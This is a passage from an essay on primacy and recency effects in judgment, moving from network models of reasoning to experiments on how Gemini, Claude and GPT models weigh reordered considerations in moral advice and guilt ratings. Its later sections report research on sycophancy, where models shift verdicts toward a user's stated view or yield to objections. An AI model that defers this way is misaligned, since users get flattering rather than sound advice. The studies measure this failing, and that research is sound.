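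Mehlhorn and Jahn then ran five simulations and correlated the activation of the explanations with people's response times. A more negative correlation means a better fit, because higher activation should go with faster responses. The correlations in the table come from a revised version of the paper, *Modeling Information Integration with Parallel Constraint Satisfaction*.

| Simulation | Activations carried over? | Older symptoms | Coherent trials | Incoherent trials |
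|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | disconnected | −.58 | −.63 |
| 2 | no | disconnected | about the same | about the same |
| 3 | no | fade, weak input | −.66 | −.73 |
| 4 | no | fade, strong input | −.70 | −.81 |
| 5 | no | full strength, strong input | −.75 | −.85 |

Carrying over the activations made no difference because, as Mehlhorn and Jahn explain, activation from the current symptom overwrites the starting activations. Fading input did better, and they conclude that the results support UECHO's approach.

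The support for fading is weaker than that conclusion suggests, because the simulation with no fading had the best correlations. But after an incoherent symptom, it did not clearly separate the current explanation from the one people had just rejected. The simulations with fading did separate the two but still got the changes over time wrong. Each correlation is also based on at most nine averages, covering three kinds of explanation at three points in the trial. Mehlhorn and Jahn suspect that people reason more deliberately in incoherent trials, and this kind of network does not model deliberate reasoning.

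These simulations also don't rule out primacy from a judgment that sustains itself, because none in the set both carried activations over and kept the older symptoms connected. In the simulation that carried activations over, Mehlhorn and Jahn disconnected the older symptoms completely. A network's starting point affects its final state only if it has more than one stable state. Disconnecting the older symptoms in the one-unit network leaves a total input of −0.5, and the network settles at −0.96 whether it starts from +0.96 or from 0, even when *J* is 1.5.

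Hagmayer and Kostopoulou did combine the two. Their network has two rival diagnoses, A and B, and receives nine pieces of evidence: three that favor A, three that fit both and three that favor B. Each time the network settles, it passes its activations to the next step, and the input from older evidence shrinks by a factor of exp(−Λ) with every new item. The direction of the effect depended on the size of Λ:

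- With strong fading (Λ = 1), an item keeps only 37% of its input after one more item arrives. The version of the network with fixed links always ended on B, which is recency.
- With weak fading (Λ = 0.1), an item keeps 90%. The same network always ended on A, which is primacy.

Even with weak fading, the last three items supply about 1.8 times as much input as the first three (exp(0.6) ≈ 1.8). The network therefore ended on A even though its input, on balance, weighed against A. The one-unit network does the same when *J* is 1.5 and the older reason fades to 60%. One possible reason the carried-over state mattered here is that rival diagnoses suppress each other with a weight of −0.2, compared with −0.04 in Mehlhorn and Jahn's simulations, though the networks also differ in other ways.

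Hagmayer and Kostopoulou based the design on a 2012 experiment in which physicians received evidence in this order. By the end, 56% still preferred the diagnosis they had favored at first, 38% had switched to the one the last items supported, and 6% correctly judged the two equally likely. The network with fixed links chose A in 80% of runs overall, but that figure depends on the range from which the modelers drew Λ. The human percentages don't establish primacy by themselves either, because without testing the reverse sequence, we can't tell whether physicians would prefer the same diagnosis in either order.

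### What training did to the order effect

The recency effect in the naval experiment disappeared with training. Wang and colleagues attribute this to confidence, arguing that people with little experience overreact to each new clue and become harder to sway as they gain experience. The students' beliefs did swing less between clues as training went on, although the change was not significant in one of the three groups.

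UECHO represents growing confidence by slowing the decay of activations, reducing the effect of new evidence, and giving hypotheses some support of their own from past experience. Wang and colleagues trained the network on the same trials as the students and report a remarkably good match. The network does reproduce the decline. When it was trained on equal numbers of friendly and hostile aircraft, its order effect fell from 8.4 points after the first block to 0.8 after the fourth. But although it got the direction right, it greatly overestimated the size of the effect before training, when its final beliefs were 23.3 and 76.7. That gap of 53 points is six times as large as the students' gap of 9.

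The experiment doesn't isolate confidence, because the students rated only their belief that the aircraft was friendly, not how sure they were of that rating. They could also have learned the answer for each combination of clues. In the group with equal numbers, each block of training had eight aircraft on a commercial route that gave no response, four of them friendly and four hostile. A student who remembered that this combination meant even odds would no longer have to weigh one clue against the other. A person facing the dollar-store dilemma gets no such feedback, so there is less reason to expect practice to remove an order effect there.

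Wang and colleagues note that they modeled only recency, and that explaining primacy with the same mechanism would be a strong test of UECHO.

### Recency from error-correcting learning

Recency follows from the delta rule as well as from fading input. The delta rule is the learning method in Van Overwalle and Jordens's dissonance model, and psychologists have also used it to model how people form impressions of individuals and groups. *A Recurrent Connectionist Model of Group Biases* (Van Rooy, Van Overwalle and colleagues, 2003) describes a network with units for groups, good and bad qualities, and particular acts. With each new item about a group member, the network corrects its links by a fraction of the error. This fraction, the learning rate, is typically between .01 and .20.

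In its simplest form, as *Confidence of probabilistic predictions modulates the cortical response to pain* gives it, the rule is

V_n = V_(n−1) + α(R_n − V_(n−1))

Here V is the current estimate, R_n is the new item and α is the learning rate. Suppose V is an impression of a stranger that starts at 0, a good deed counts as +1 and a bad deed as −1. With a learning rate of 0.2, the good deed raises the impression to 0.2. The bad deed is then 1.2 away from the network's estimate, so it lowers the impression by 0.24, to −0.04. In the reverse order, the impression ends at +0.04. The second deed has the larger effect in both cases because it is further from the estimate when it arrives.

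The order effect grows with the amount of information. Four good deeds followed by four bad ones leave the impression at −0.35, and the reverse order leaves it at +0.35. A higher learning rate also increases the effect. The halfway rule in the earlier table of ways to combine reasons is the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.5.

The recency effect comes from the constant learning rate. If the rate is 1 for the first item and 1/2 for the second, V is the average of the two, and both orders end at 0. A rate that falls faster gives primacy, so with rates of 1 and 1/4, a good deed followed by a bad one leaves the impression at +0.5. Bayesian models behave more like the averaging rule, because they give new items less weight as confidence in the estimate grows. Wang and colleagues' explanation of why training removed the order effect relies on a similar idea.

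### Six predictions

Models that can produce either primacy or recency are hard to test, and people's behavior also varies. According to *Flexible categorization in perceptual decision making*, people may give more weight to early evidence, to late evidence or to neither, depending on the task and the stimulus. Yoo, Bahg and colleagues (2025), in *People display consistent recency and primacy effects in behavior and neural activity*, report both effects in judgments of value as well as perception. Neumann, in a review of *Social Connectionism*, a collection of delta-rule models by Van Overwalle and others, warns that an explanation for everything is empty. This objection is strong when researchers choose the rate of fading after seeing the results, but weaker when they state their assumption in advance, especially if an experimenter can change the assumed condition and see whether the order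 effect changes with it.

1. If all the considerations arrive at once, their order should have no effect. This assumes that they enter the network together and at equal strength, before it has begun to settle. An order effect within a single message would therefore count against the plain consonance model as a description of the judge, unless the judge takes in the message piece by piece and forms a leaning along the way.

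2. If earlier considerations lose strength, the later side should gain, provided that the judge's leaning does not sustain itself. The effect should grow as more material separates the two sides, and repeating the earlier consideration just before the verdict should shrink it. A memory that fades by design is not enough to establish the assumption. Morita (2025), in *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models*, found that a type of artificial network whose memory should favor recent items instead remembered the earliest ones better.

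3. If a judge forms a leaning before the other side arrives, and the leaning sustains itself, the earlier side should gain. The self-support has to be strong enough to outweigh any fading, and the judge needs time to settle in between. Presenting the sides in separate steps should therefore produce more primacy than presenting them together. People don't always hold on to a first impression in this way. *Contrast bias, not confirmation bias, shapes daily impression updating*, a 2026 study that compared distorted versions of Bayesian updating, found the opposite tendency when people revised their impressions from day to day.

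4. Committing to a verdict midway should protect the side that came first. The assumption is that the commitment adds a force of its own, like the completed act in the consonance model. In the one-unit network with *J* at 0.5 and the older reason at 60%, a verdict to buy that adds +0.4 changes the final leaning from −0.36 to +0.36. In *Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence*, an interim judgment likewise shifted people from recency to primacy, compared with an interim response that had nothing to do with the evidence. *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex* describes a related result, in which evidence that agrees with an earlier judgment has more influence on the next one. A rating may not commit anyone to a side, however. The mock jurors in Qiao and Lagnado's study who rated guilt after every piece of evidence showed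 recency.

5. Order effects should be larger in close cases and when the judge has little confidence. The first half assumes only that order moves the judgment by a limited amount, so it applies to primacy and recency alike. The second half rests on Wang and colleagues' assumption that inexperienced judges overreact to whatever is new, so it applies to recency. Confidence in an interim verdict may work the other way. In *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*, people who were more confident in an initial decision gave more weight to later evidence that supported it. An experimenter should therefore measure confidence in the interim verdict separately from familiarity with the kind of case.

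6. Judges should re-rate the considerations to fit the verdict they are leaning toward. This assumes that influence runs from the verdict back to the considerations, as in the coherence shifts described earlier. A network with fixed links can change how far it accepts a consideration, but not which side that consideration supports. The physicians in the 2012 experiment changed their view of which diagnosis a symptom supported, and they did so most with the neutral symptoms. To explain this, Hagmayer and Kostopoulou had to let the links themselves vary, and showed that shifting them toward the leading diagnosis can raise the network's harmony. Combined with self-sustaining judgments, the prediction is that a neutral consideration placed between the two sides will seem to favor whichever side came first. An experimenter can check this by comparing its rating in each order with the rating from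 judges who see it alone.

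## Pro and con in one message or across two turns: 48,000 simulated conversations

The dollar-store case comes from an experiment in which Tennant and colleagues gave four language models the same two considerations in both orders, sometimes in one message and sometimes in two. The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. A dissonance network should show no order effect when both considerations arrive together but may show one when they arrive separately, so comparing one message with two is the most informative part of the design.

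### One dilemma in four versions

The 200 dilemmas come from *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning. Half are everyday problems for a person, and half are higher-risk problems for an AI agent. Each has one reason for an action, one reason against it and no obvious right answer.

The user's side of each conversation followed a script. In the dollar-store case, the four basic versions were:

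| Version | First message | Second message | Third message |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message, reason for buying first | scenario, supplies for the event, unethical labor | "So what do I do?" | |
| One message, reason against buying first | scenario, unethical labor, supplies for the event | "So what do I do?" | |
| Two messages, reason for buying first | scenario, supplies for the event | unethical labor | "So what do I do?" |
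| Two messages, reason against buying first | scenario, unethical labor | supplies for the event | "So what do I do?" |

The model wrote a free-form reply after every message, so in the two-message versions it had already responded to the first consideration when the second arrived.

A judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated each reply from −1 (definitely don't do it) to +1 (definitely do it) in steps of 0.25. A rating of +0.25 means doing part of the action, and +0.5 means doing most of it or doing it with qualifications. GPT-5.4 Pro's advice to buy the essentials and skip the rest could fit either rating. Two people checked a sample of 50 items per model. The judge's rating matched theirs exactly in 86% of cases, and the two people matched each other in 94%.

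A one-step error makes little difference to a reply rated +0.5, but it can matter for one rated near zero. Some reversals are also between fairly similar answers. For example, advice to report a problem only in private gets +0.25, while advice to let a friend deal with it gets −0.25.

Tennant and colleagues crossed the four versions with two other factors. The user supported the action, opposed it or stated no view. The conversation either went straight to the final question or first included an extra message, which was either small talk or a relevant new constraint, written normally or in capital letters. With 200 dilemmas, four versions, three user views and five kinds of conversation, each model had 12,000 conversations.

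In some dilemmas the second message reveals nothing new. The dollar-store scenario already mentions the tight budget, the cheap goods and the sweatshops. The two considerations restate these facts as reasons, so in the two-message version the later message only adds emphasis. Other scenarios leave out information that the considerations then add, such as a couple's worry about exploiting another woman's body in a dilemma about hiring a surrogate mother. The experiment's averages therefore don't separate the effect of the order of information from the effect of the order of emphasis.

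### Recency when the considerations arrive separately

The order of the two considerations had no significant effect on any model's final rating when both came in one message, but when they came in separate messages, every model gave more weight to the later one (p < .001).

The table gives these effects as odds ratios, calculated from the coefficients Tennant and colleagues report. The first two columns of figures compare the two orders. A value above 1 means a rating further toward doing the action was more likely when the reason for it came last. The final two columns compare two messages with one, keeping the order the same.

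| Model | Order effect, one message | Order effect, two messages | Effect of splitting, reason against last | Effect of splitting, reason for last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.10 | 1.55 | 0.78 | 1.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.02 | 1.66 | 0.82 | 1.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.04 | 1.48 | 0.72 | 1.02 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1.04 | 1.64 | 0.78 | 1.23 |

Suppose Gemini 3.1 Pro has a 50% chance of recommending an action when the reason against it comes last in a two-message conversation. An odds ratio of 1.66 means the chance rises to 62% when the reason for the action comes last.

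The models showed similar order effects, but the shifts behind them differed. Splitting the message moved Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro toward whichever reason came last. It moved Claude away from the action when the objection came last, but hardly moved it when the reason in favor did. Gemini 2.5 Pro was similar to Claude, since its shift toward a late reason in favor was not significant. Greater weight on late objections describes these two models' results better than a general preference for the latest reason.

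Changing the order of the considerations reversed the verdict in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, at 22.3%. Switching between one message and two reversed it in 10% to 24% of cases. These figures combine all user views and conversation types, including those where a new constraint came after both original considerations.

The recency effect was already present in the reply to the second consideration, before the user asked "So what do I do?", so that question can't have caused it. Tennant and colleagues compared replies at this point while checking another part of the experiment. For the two Gemini models and GPT-5.4 Pro, the odds ratios between the two-message orders were about 2.0 to 2.2 in the everyday dilemmas and 2.9 to 3.8 in those about AI agents. Claude's were about 1.5 in both. Five of these eight differences were significant. Most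 of the ratios are larger than those for the final ratings, probably because a new constraint often changed the final answer, which weakened the effect of the original order.

The recency effect in these conversations depends on what the new message says. Small talk, such as a remark about the weather, changed the average rating by less than 0.03 points, while a relevant constraint changed it by up to 0.66 points in the everyday dilemmas. In the dollar-store case, for example, the user adds that the event starts in ten minutes and that the charity's main donor boycotts the store. Claude responded least to such constraints. In the AI-agent dilemmas, its rating moved only 0.15 points on average when the constraint favored the action.

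Tennant and colleagues treat these larger shifts as appropriate responses to relevant information. But the constraint always came after the original considerations, so recency could explain part of the shift. To measure how much, an experimenter would have to put the same constraint in the first message.

### Comparison with the network predictions

The one-message result fits the first prediction, that order should have no effect when all the considerations arrive together. It fits other accounts equally well, including one in which the judge simply adds up the reasons.

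The second prediction was that if earlier considerations lose strength, the later side should gain, and the gain should grow with the amount of text between the two sides. Splitting the message put a reply, often a few hundred words long, between the considerations, and a recency effect appeared, as fading would predict. However, splitting the message also gave the second consideration its own message and let the model give advice before seeing it. Putting neutral text of the same length between the considerations in a single message would show whether distance alone is enough to produce the effect.

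If a model's initial leaning sustained itself, presenting the two sides in separate turns should have produced more primacy than presenting them in one message. In all four models, it produced less. Any such leaning was too weak to outweigh whatever favored the later consideration.

The fourth prediction was that committing to a verdict midway would protect the side that came first. In the two-message versions, the later consideration counted for more even though the model had already replied to the earlier one, so a strong protective effect is unlikely. A weaker one is possible, because every two-message conversation included a first reply and recency might have been stronger without it.

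The first reply also doesn't always take the side of the first consideration. In another printed conversation, a user asks whether to expose a resort's unethical practices and starts with a reason not to, which is that they could keep enjoying their vacation. Claude called this argument weak and suggested documenting the practices and reporting them. The user then added that the managers were exploiting local people and damaging the environment. Claude's first reply already agreed with this second consideration, so sticking to that advice would favor the later side. To test the prediction properly, researchers would have to look separately at conversations where the first reply favored the first consideration.

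Other experiments suggest that a model's earlier answer does influence its later judgment. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, gave eight models moral dilemmas together with a position that they attributed to the model itself, the user or another AI. The models generally gave more weight to a position when the prompt described it as their own previous answer. Tennant and colleagues' recency effect may therefore be a net effect, in which the later consideration outweighs the influence of the earlier answer.

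### How many reversals came from order

Tennant and colleagues ran each version once, at temperature 0 and with a fixed seed (a number that makes random draws repeatable), so they did not measure how often repeated runs disagree. They acknowledge that some variation remains and say cost kept them from using more seeds.

Random variation is a poor explanation for the direction of the effect, because it would sometimes favor the earlier consideration and sometimes the later one. It also wouldn't produce recency in all four models when the considerations came in two messages but not when they came in one. Errors by the judge model are unlikely to explain the pattern either, because its instructions contained the scenario, the proposed action and the reply to rate, but no information about the version.

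The 13% to 22% of verdicts that reversed are harder to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Pro's odds ratio of 1.55 corresponds to an increase of at most 11 percentage points in the chance of recommending an action, from about 44.5% to 55.5%, but the model reversed its verdict in 22.3% of cases. If the statistical model is roughly right, at least a quarter of those reversals probably favored the earlier consideration. Some dilemmas may really lead the model to favor whichever consideration comes first, but because each version was run only once, the same pattern could appear if the model simply answers the same prompt differently from run to run.

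Repeat disagreement on moral questions can be substantial. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) asked eleven models about 240 short moral vignettes, 21 times each. For the three models most easily moved by a user's opinion, between 175 and 223 vignettes got the same answer every time, so 7% to 27% got at least one different answer. These figures aren't estimates of repeat disagreement in Tennant and colleagues' experiment. Huang and Zhang used the providers' default temperatures, and the chance that two particular answers differ is smaller than the chance that 21 answers aren't all the same. On the other hand, the models answered most of Huang and Zhang's vignettes decisively, whereas Tennant and colleagues chose dilemmas on which reasonable people could disagree.

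The choice of hard dilemmas also affects the flip rate in another way. In Huang and Zhang's study, a user's disagreement changed far more verdicts when the model's answers were already divided. A mildly worded opposing opinion had an effect about 40 percentage points larger on these vignettes than on those where all 21 answers agreed. If order works similarly, it would reverse fewer verdicts in ordinary requests for advice, where one side is usually stronger.

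Even a model that always gave the same answer to the same prompt could reverse its verdict after a trivial change in wording, such as replacing "inexpensive" with "cheap". Tennant and colleagues didn't include rewordings that kept the order fixed, so their flip rate doesn't show how much more disruptive reordering is than any other small edit.

### The non-significant effect within one message

A non-significant result doesn't rule out an order effect within a single message. All four estimates in the table lean slightly toward recency. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the effect would have just reached significance (p = .04) without the adjustment for multiple comparisons.

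Based on the standard errors, the 95% intervals for one message have upper ends at odds ratios between 1.12 and 1.21, while those for two messages have lower ends between 1.34 and 1.51. An order effect within one message could therefore have gone undetected, but it is likely to be clearly smaller than the effect across two. Tennant and colleagues also tested the difference directly by letting the order effect vary with the number of messages. This improved the fit of their statistical model considerably (χ² = 118.85, p < .001), which is better evidence of a difference than one significant result and one non-significant result.

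These intervals are probably too narrow. Each dilemma appears in 60 of a model's conversations, and the analysis allows dilemmas to differ in their average rating but not in how strongly order affects them. It therefore treats repeated results from the same dilemma as more independent than they are. The replies taken before any new constraint arrived provide a further check. Within one message, all eight comparisons show small effects, four toward recency and four toward primacy.

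Researchers can show that an effect is negligible by setting a limit in advance and testing whether the effect falls inside it. Tennant and colleagues did this for small talk, with a limit of 0.20 points in either direction, but not for order. Their limit is generous, because it would also make the average effect of a user's stated view negligible. That effect was at most 0.13 points, yet they present it as an important failing.

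Order can matter within a single prompt. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) describes a test in which the same piece of scientific evidence appeared first, fourth, seventh or tenth among neutral items. In four of the model configurations tested, the evidence changed the stated belief more when it came first, whereas the models giving moral advice favored late considerations. The tasks are too different to say which feature explains this difference, since the scientific evidence appeared among neutral items, with no opposing evidence. But the test is a reason not to assume that combining everything into one message generally removes order effects.

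### Whether a late consideration signals a preference

The recency effect could partly be a response to what the user seems to want, since someone who raises a consideration after hearing the model's advice may be objecting to that advice. Some of Tennant and colleagues' other results are relevant to this possibility.

In two-thirds of the conversations, the user stated a preference. The script replaced the model's first reply with "Well, what do you think you should do?", and the user answered that they thought they should, or should not, take the action. The model's later replies were unscripted. The two Gemini models and GPT-5.4 Pro shifted their final ratings toward the user's view by an average of 0.04 to 0.13 points (2% to 6.5% of the scale), though shifts in individual cases reached 1.5 points. The odds ratios comparing users who favored the action with users who opposed it were 1.85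 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.77 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.61 for GPT-5.4 Pro. Claude's was 1.02, which is not significantly different from no effect.

Claude's results therefore fit poorly with the idea that recency comes from deference. Claude ignored the user's plainly stated view, but a late consideration still shifted its answers. The average recency effect also appeared whichever view the user had stated, even though a model has less need to infer a preference from the order of the reasons once the user has said "I think I should buy the inexpensive items".

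Neither point settles the matter, because ignoring an opinion differs from ignoring an objection. Huang and Zhang compared messages in which the user asserted the opposite verdict with messages that only objected to the model's answer. Across ten models, susceptibility to one kind was almost unrelated to susceptibility to the other. Compared with a control without pushback, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its verdict 2.9 percentage points more often when the user stated an opposing opinion and 15.2 points more often when the user mildly disputed the answer. A late consideration resembles an objection, since it disputes the advice without saying what the user wants. Claude Opus 4.6 might likewise resist stated opinions but yield to objections.

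Conversing with a user can also make a model more favorable to that user. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models accounts of social conflicts piece by piece. The models were persistently biased toward the person telling the story when they conversed with that person, compared with when they only read the same account. These were older open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the four models here.

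The course of the conversation can also make the second message seem more important. In the resort case, Claude's first reply said the nature of the practices mattered and ended by asking what the user was weighing up. The user's next message described those practices. Someone who asks for a missing detail and receives it has good reason to focus on it. But the final verdict should be the same if the user gives that detail at the start, so this explains how recency might arise without justifying it.

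One way to test for deference is to tell the model to disregard the user's wishes and see whether the recency effect shrinks. *FIGS* (2026) describes a similar intervention for sycophancy, the tendency to go along with users at the expense of good judgment. A system prompt telling models to put accuracy first reduced it in all eight models tested, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, but also made most of them colder toward users. If the same prompt left the recency effect unchanged, deference would be a less likely cause.

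Tennant and colleagues argue that users' views influence the models' justifications as well as their verdicts. A second judge looked for "rationalizing" language, such as a reply explaining why the user's constraints absolved them of "sweatshop guilt". It found this language more often when the user had stated a view, especially in the next reply. But it also found it when the user had stated no view, so such language isn't always a sign of agreement with the user. The evidence that the verdicts shift is stronger. In repeated trials reported in *The Moral Cost of Agreement*, three versions of GPT-5.4 moved their ratings of ambiguous scenarios toward the user's stated rating, most consistently when that rating was negative.

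### Evidence from other and newer models

None of the newer studies discussed here repeats the central test, which presents the same pro and con in both orders and across separate messages. Huang and Zhang tested eleven models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and several newer ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, but they measured responses to pushback after a verdict and did not reverse the sequence. Opus 5's answers did not shift under either of the two main kinds of pushback, even on vignettes where its answers were divided. If late considerations work like objections, Opus 5 might show a weaker recency effect than Opus 4.6, but that is a guess until someone runs the test.

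*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) also tested whether the number of messages matters, by asking 19 model configurations the same healthcare ethics questions in one continuing chat and separately. The largest average difference on any question was 0.39 points on a five-point scale, and no model shifted consistently in one direction. This doesn't conflict with Tennant and colleagues' results, because every question in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* followed the full scenario, so the chat did not separate opposing considerations. Also, splitting the message in Tennant and colleagues' experiment moved Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro one way or the other depending on which reason came last, and averaging over both orders would hide much of that effect.

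Splitting a conversation into several messages does more harm on tasks with correct answers. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), spreading the same task over several messages lowered accuracy by 36 percentage points on average across eight models and four kinds of task. Adding a clarification that didn't change the task lowered it by another 4 points. GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 did much better in coding, with at least 85% accuracy in every multi-message condition. A general loss of accuracy wouldn't by itself make a model favor the later of two considerations, but the coding results suggest that language models don't inevitably have trouble with long conversations. The recency effect in moral advice could also shrink in newer models, even if their developers never train against it directly.

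## Guilt ratings with the evidence reversed and an interim rating added

In the experiment on moral advice, the model always replied between the two messages, so the results can't isolate the effect of an interim judgment. Bessis, Wills and colleagues varied order and interim judgment separately in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (2026). They gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, summaries of criminal cases, reversed the order of the evidence, and asked for an interim rating of guilt in about half the trials.

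### One case in four versions

The design copies an experiment on people that Wojciechowski, White and colleagues describe in *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making* (2025). It uses six real but simplified Polish cases. Each summary opens with the charge, followed by an incriminating part and an exonerating part. In one case, police searched Mateusz S. and found 0.43 grams of powder. The two parts were:

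- Incriminating: a field test indicated amphetamine, and Mateusz S. admitted buying it from a man he knew only as "Hary".
- Exonerating: a police laboratory found that the powder was a different substance, which was not on the list of controlled drugs.

Either part could come first. The model either read both parts and gave one rating, or rated guilt after the first part and again after the second. Ratings ran from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty), and the model was instructed to write only the number. Each trial was a new conversation with a randomly chosen case and version. Bessis and colleagues ran 720 trials for each model and prompt, or about 30 for each version of each case. Random variation between runs therefore largely averages out, unlike in the experiment on moral advice.

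The human participants were 40 criminal court judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 defense attorneys and 40 people without legal training. They read the cases in printed booklets in their own time, so nobody could check that they followed the order. Wojciechowski and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 52 students in a supervised classroom and again found effects of both the order and the interim rating. Three weeks later, the students judged the same cases with the names changed. The order effect remained, but the effect of the interim rating disappeared. Many students said they recognized the cases.

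### Evidence and values

Whether Mateusz S. had amphetamine is a question of fact, so Bayes' rule applies. The laboratory result should outweigh the field test and the confession in either order, because a buyer can be wrong about what he bought. A court relies on values when it decides how sure it must be before convicting someone, but Bessis and colleagues did not ask for a verdict. People separate facts from values less clearly. Wojciechowski and colleagues suggest that the lay participants may have read the summaries as morality stories and judged them by their own experiences and values.

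An order effect is easier to call a mistake in guilt ratings than in judgments about whether to buy from the dollar store, which no laboratory result could settle. But the size of the effect on guilt ratings is weak evidence of how far order would shift a judgment about sweatshop goods.

The effect of an interim rating is more likely to carry over, because psychologists first found it in judgments that didn't involve evidence. White, Pothos and Busemeyer (2014), in *Sometimes it does hurt to ask*, showed people pairs of images and found that their rating of the second depended on whether they had rated the first. Rating a positive image first led people to rate the negative image after it more negatively, and rating a negative image first led them to rate the positive one more positively. White, Pothos and Jarrett (2020), in *The cost of asking*, found the same pattern in four opinion surveys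 with 868 people from 84 organizations.

### The recency effect with and without an interim rating

The table gives the average final ratings under the baseline prompt. The recency effect is the difference between the two orders.

| Judge | Interim rating | Exonerating part last | Incriminating part last | Recency effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | no | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o | yes | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
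| GPT-5.2 | no | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | yes | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |
| People | no | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People | yes | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |

In all three groups, the recency effect was larger with an interim rating. This is the opposite of the fourth prediction, that committing to a judgment midway should protect the side that came first.

The overall order effect was significant in all three groups (p < .001), as was the increase in recency with an interim rating (p < .001 for each model, p = .004 for people). When all three groups were analyzed together, the size of this increase did not differ significantly between them (F = 1.05, p = .35), but the human ratings varied so widely that the test could easily have missed a difference.

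A very small p-value for a model doesn't mean its order effect is large. GPT-5.2's order effect is about a third of the human one, but its test statistic is larger (F = 71 against 54) because its answers to any one case hardly vary. More trials make the averages for these six cases more precise, but they don't show how common the effect is in other cases. Wojciechowski and colleagues chose these cases partly because they seemed likely to produce the two biases. Even so, on a 0-to-1 scale, the order effect in human ratings ranged from 0.29 in the amphetamine case to zero in a case about a stolen phone. The two parts of the phone case didn't really conflict, since they differed mainly on whether the thief had an accomplice.

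The averages in the table are also less precise than they look. Because the program drew the cases at random, each cell contains a slightly different mix of them, and the models' ratings differ much more between cases than between orders. The tests of the interim rating's effect on recency adjust for the mix. The reported statistics imply an adjusted increase in recency of roughly 1.0 point for GPT-4o and 0.6 for GPT-5.2, compared with 0.57 and 0.37 in the table. The mix of cases alone could explain GPT-5.2's small recency effect of 0.23 with a single rating, which Bessis and colleagues don't test separately.

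The main trials ran at temperature 1, the default setting. Bessis and colleagues repeated the baseline at 0.2, where answers vary less, and the average ratings for each version of each case correlated almost perfectly with the originals (r = 0.996 for GPT-4o and 0.989 for GPT-5.2). This is good evidence that GPT-4o's order effect doesn't depend on temperature. It is weak evidence for GPT-5.2, because its ratings differ so much between cases that the correlation would be about as high even if the order effect had vanished.

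### What the interim rating did to the final one

The interim rating increased the recency effect in both people and GPT-4o, but in different ways. In people, it moved the final rating toward the later evidence in both orders, lowering it by 0.54 points when the exonerating part came last and raising it by 0.39 when the incriminating part did. In GPT-4o, it raised the final rating in both orders, by 0.70 points when the exonerating part came last and by 1.27 when the incriminating part did. GPT-5.2 fell in between, with almost no change (−0.04) when the exonerating part came last and a rise of 0.33 when the incriminating part did.

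The rise in GPT-4o's guilt ratings across both orders was significant (p < .001), and the overall effect of an interim rating differed significantly between the three groups. Bessis and colleagues call the rise a "measurement bias" to distinguish it from the human pattern. The rise also makes GPT-4o a less clear counterexample to the fourth prediction. When the incriminating part came first, the interim rating moved GPT-4o's final answer toward the first side, as predicted. The recency effect grew only because the rise was larger when the incriminating part came second.

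Bessis and colleagues suggest that the model may anchor on its own earlier answer, which stays in the conversation. Anchoring would pull the final rating toward the interim one. This could explain a rise when the incriminating part came first, since the interim rating was then probably high. It could explain the rise in the other order only if GPT-4o also gave fairly high ratings after reading the exonerating part. The paper doesn't report the interim ratings, so readers can't check this. Bessis and colleagues propose replacing the interim rating with a question unrelated to guilt. If the final ratings still rose, the cause would be the extra exchange rather than the interim judgment.

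Two theories predict the human pattern. One is Hogarth and Einhorn's 1992 belief-adjustment model, in which people start from their current belief and adjust it for new information. As Qiao and Lagnado explain, the model predicts recency in short, simple tasks if people give a judgment after each item, and primacy if they give only one at the end. But for complex tasks such as legal cases, it predicts recency either way.

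The other theory uses the mathematics of quantum probability but not the physics. Wojciechowski and colleagues sketch the judge's state as an arrow, and "guilty" and "innocent" as two axes at right angles. The closer the arrow is to an axis, the more probable that answer. Evidence turns the arrow, and giving an answer moves it onto the axis for that answer. Suppose (with invented angles) that the incriminating part leaves the arrow 20° from the guilty axis, on the side away from innocent, and that the exonerating part then turns it 60° toward innocent.

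- Without an interim judgment, the arrow ends 40° from the guilty axis, and the probability of answering "innocent" is sin² 40°, or 41%.
- With an interim judgment of "guilty", the arrow turns from the axis itself and ends at 60°, for a probability of sin² 60°, or 75%.

If the arrow had started 20° from the guilty axis on the near side, the predictions would reverse, to 97% without the interim judgment and 75% with it. The full theory therefore needs further assumptions to predict the direction of the effect. White and colleagues found that both theories can broadly account for the survey results. They consider cognitive dissonance a poor explanation because the items in their experiments were unrelated and so could not be inconsistent with each other. This objection doesn't apply to the legal cases, where both parts concern the same charge.

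Not every experiment on people finds that an interim judgment increases recency. In *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017) tested constraint-satisfaction models like Holyoak and Simon's. They reasoned that stating a leaning midway should strengthen the first interpretation and might produce primacy. In their second study, 332 people judged whether an employee had stolen money from a company safe. About half had to say midway through the evidence whether they leaned toward guilty or not guilty.

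| | Incriminating evidence first | Exonerating evidence first | Recency effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leaning requested | 54% | 69% | 15 points |
| Leaning requested | 53% | 64% | 11 points |

The percentages are the average estimated probability of guilt. The leaning reduced the recency effect slightly, as the fourth prediction implied, but the reduction was far from statistically significant. Participants re-rated the evidence to fit their verdict, so these coherence shifts can occur in people who still show recency.

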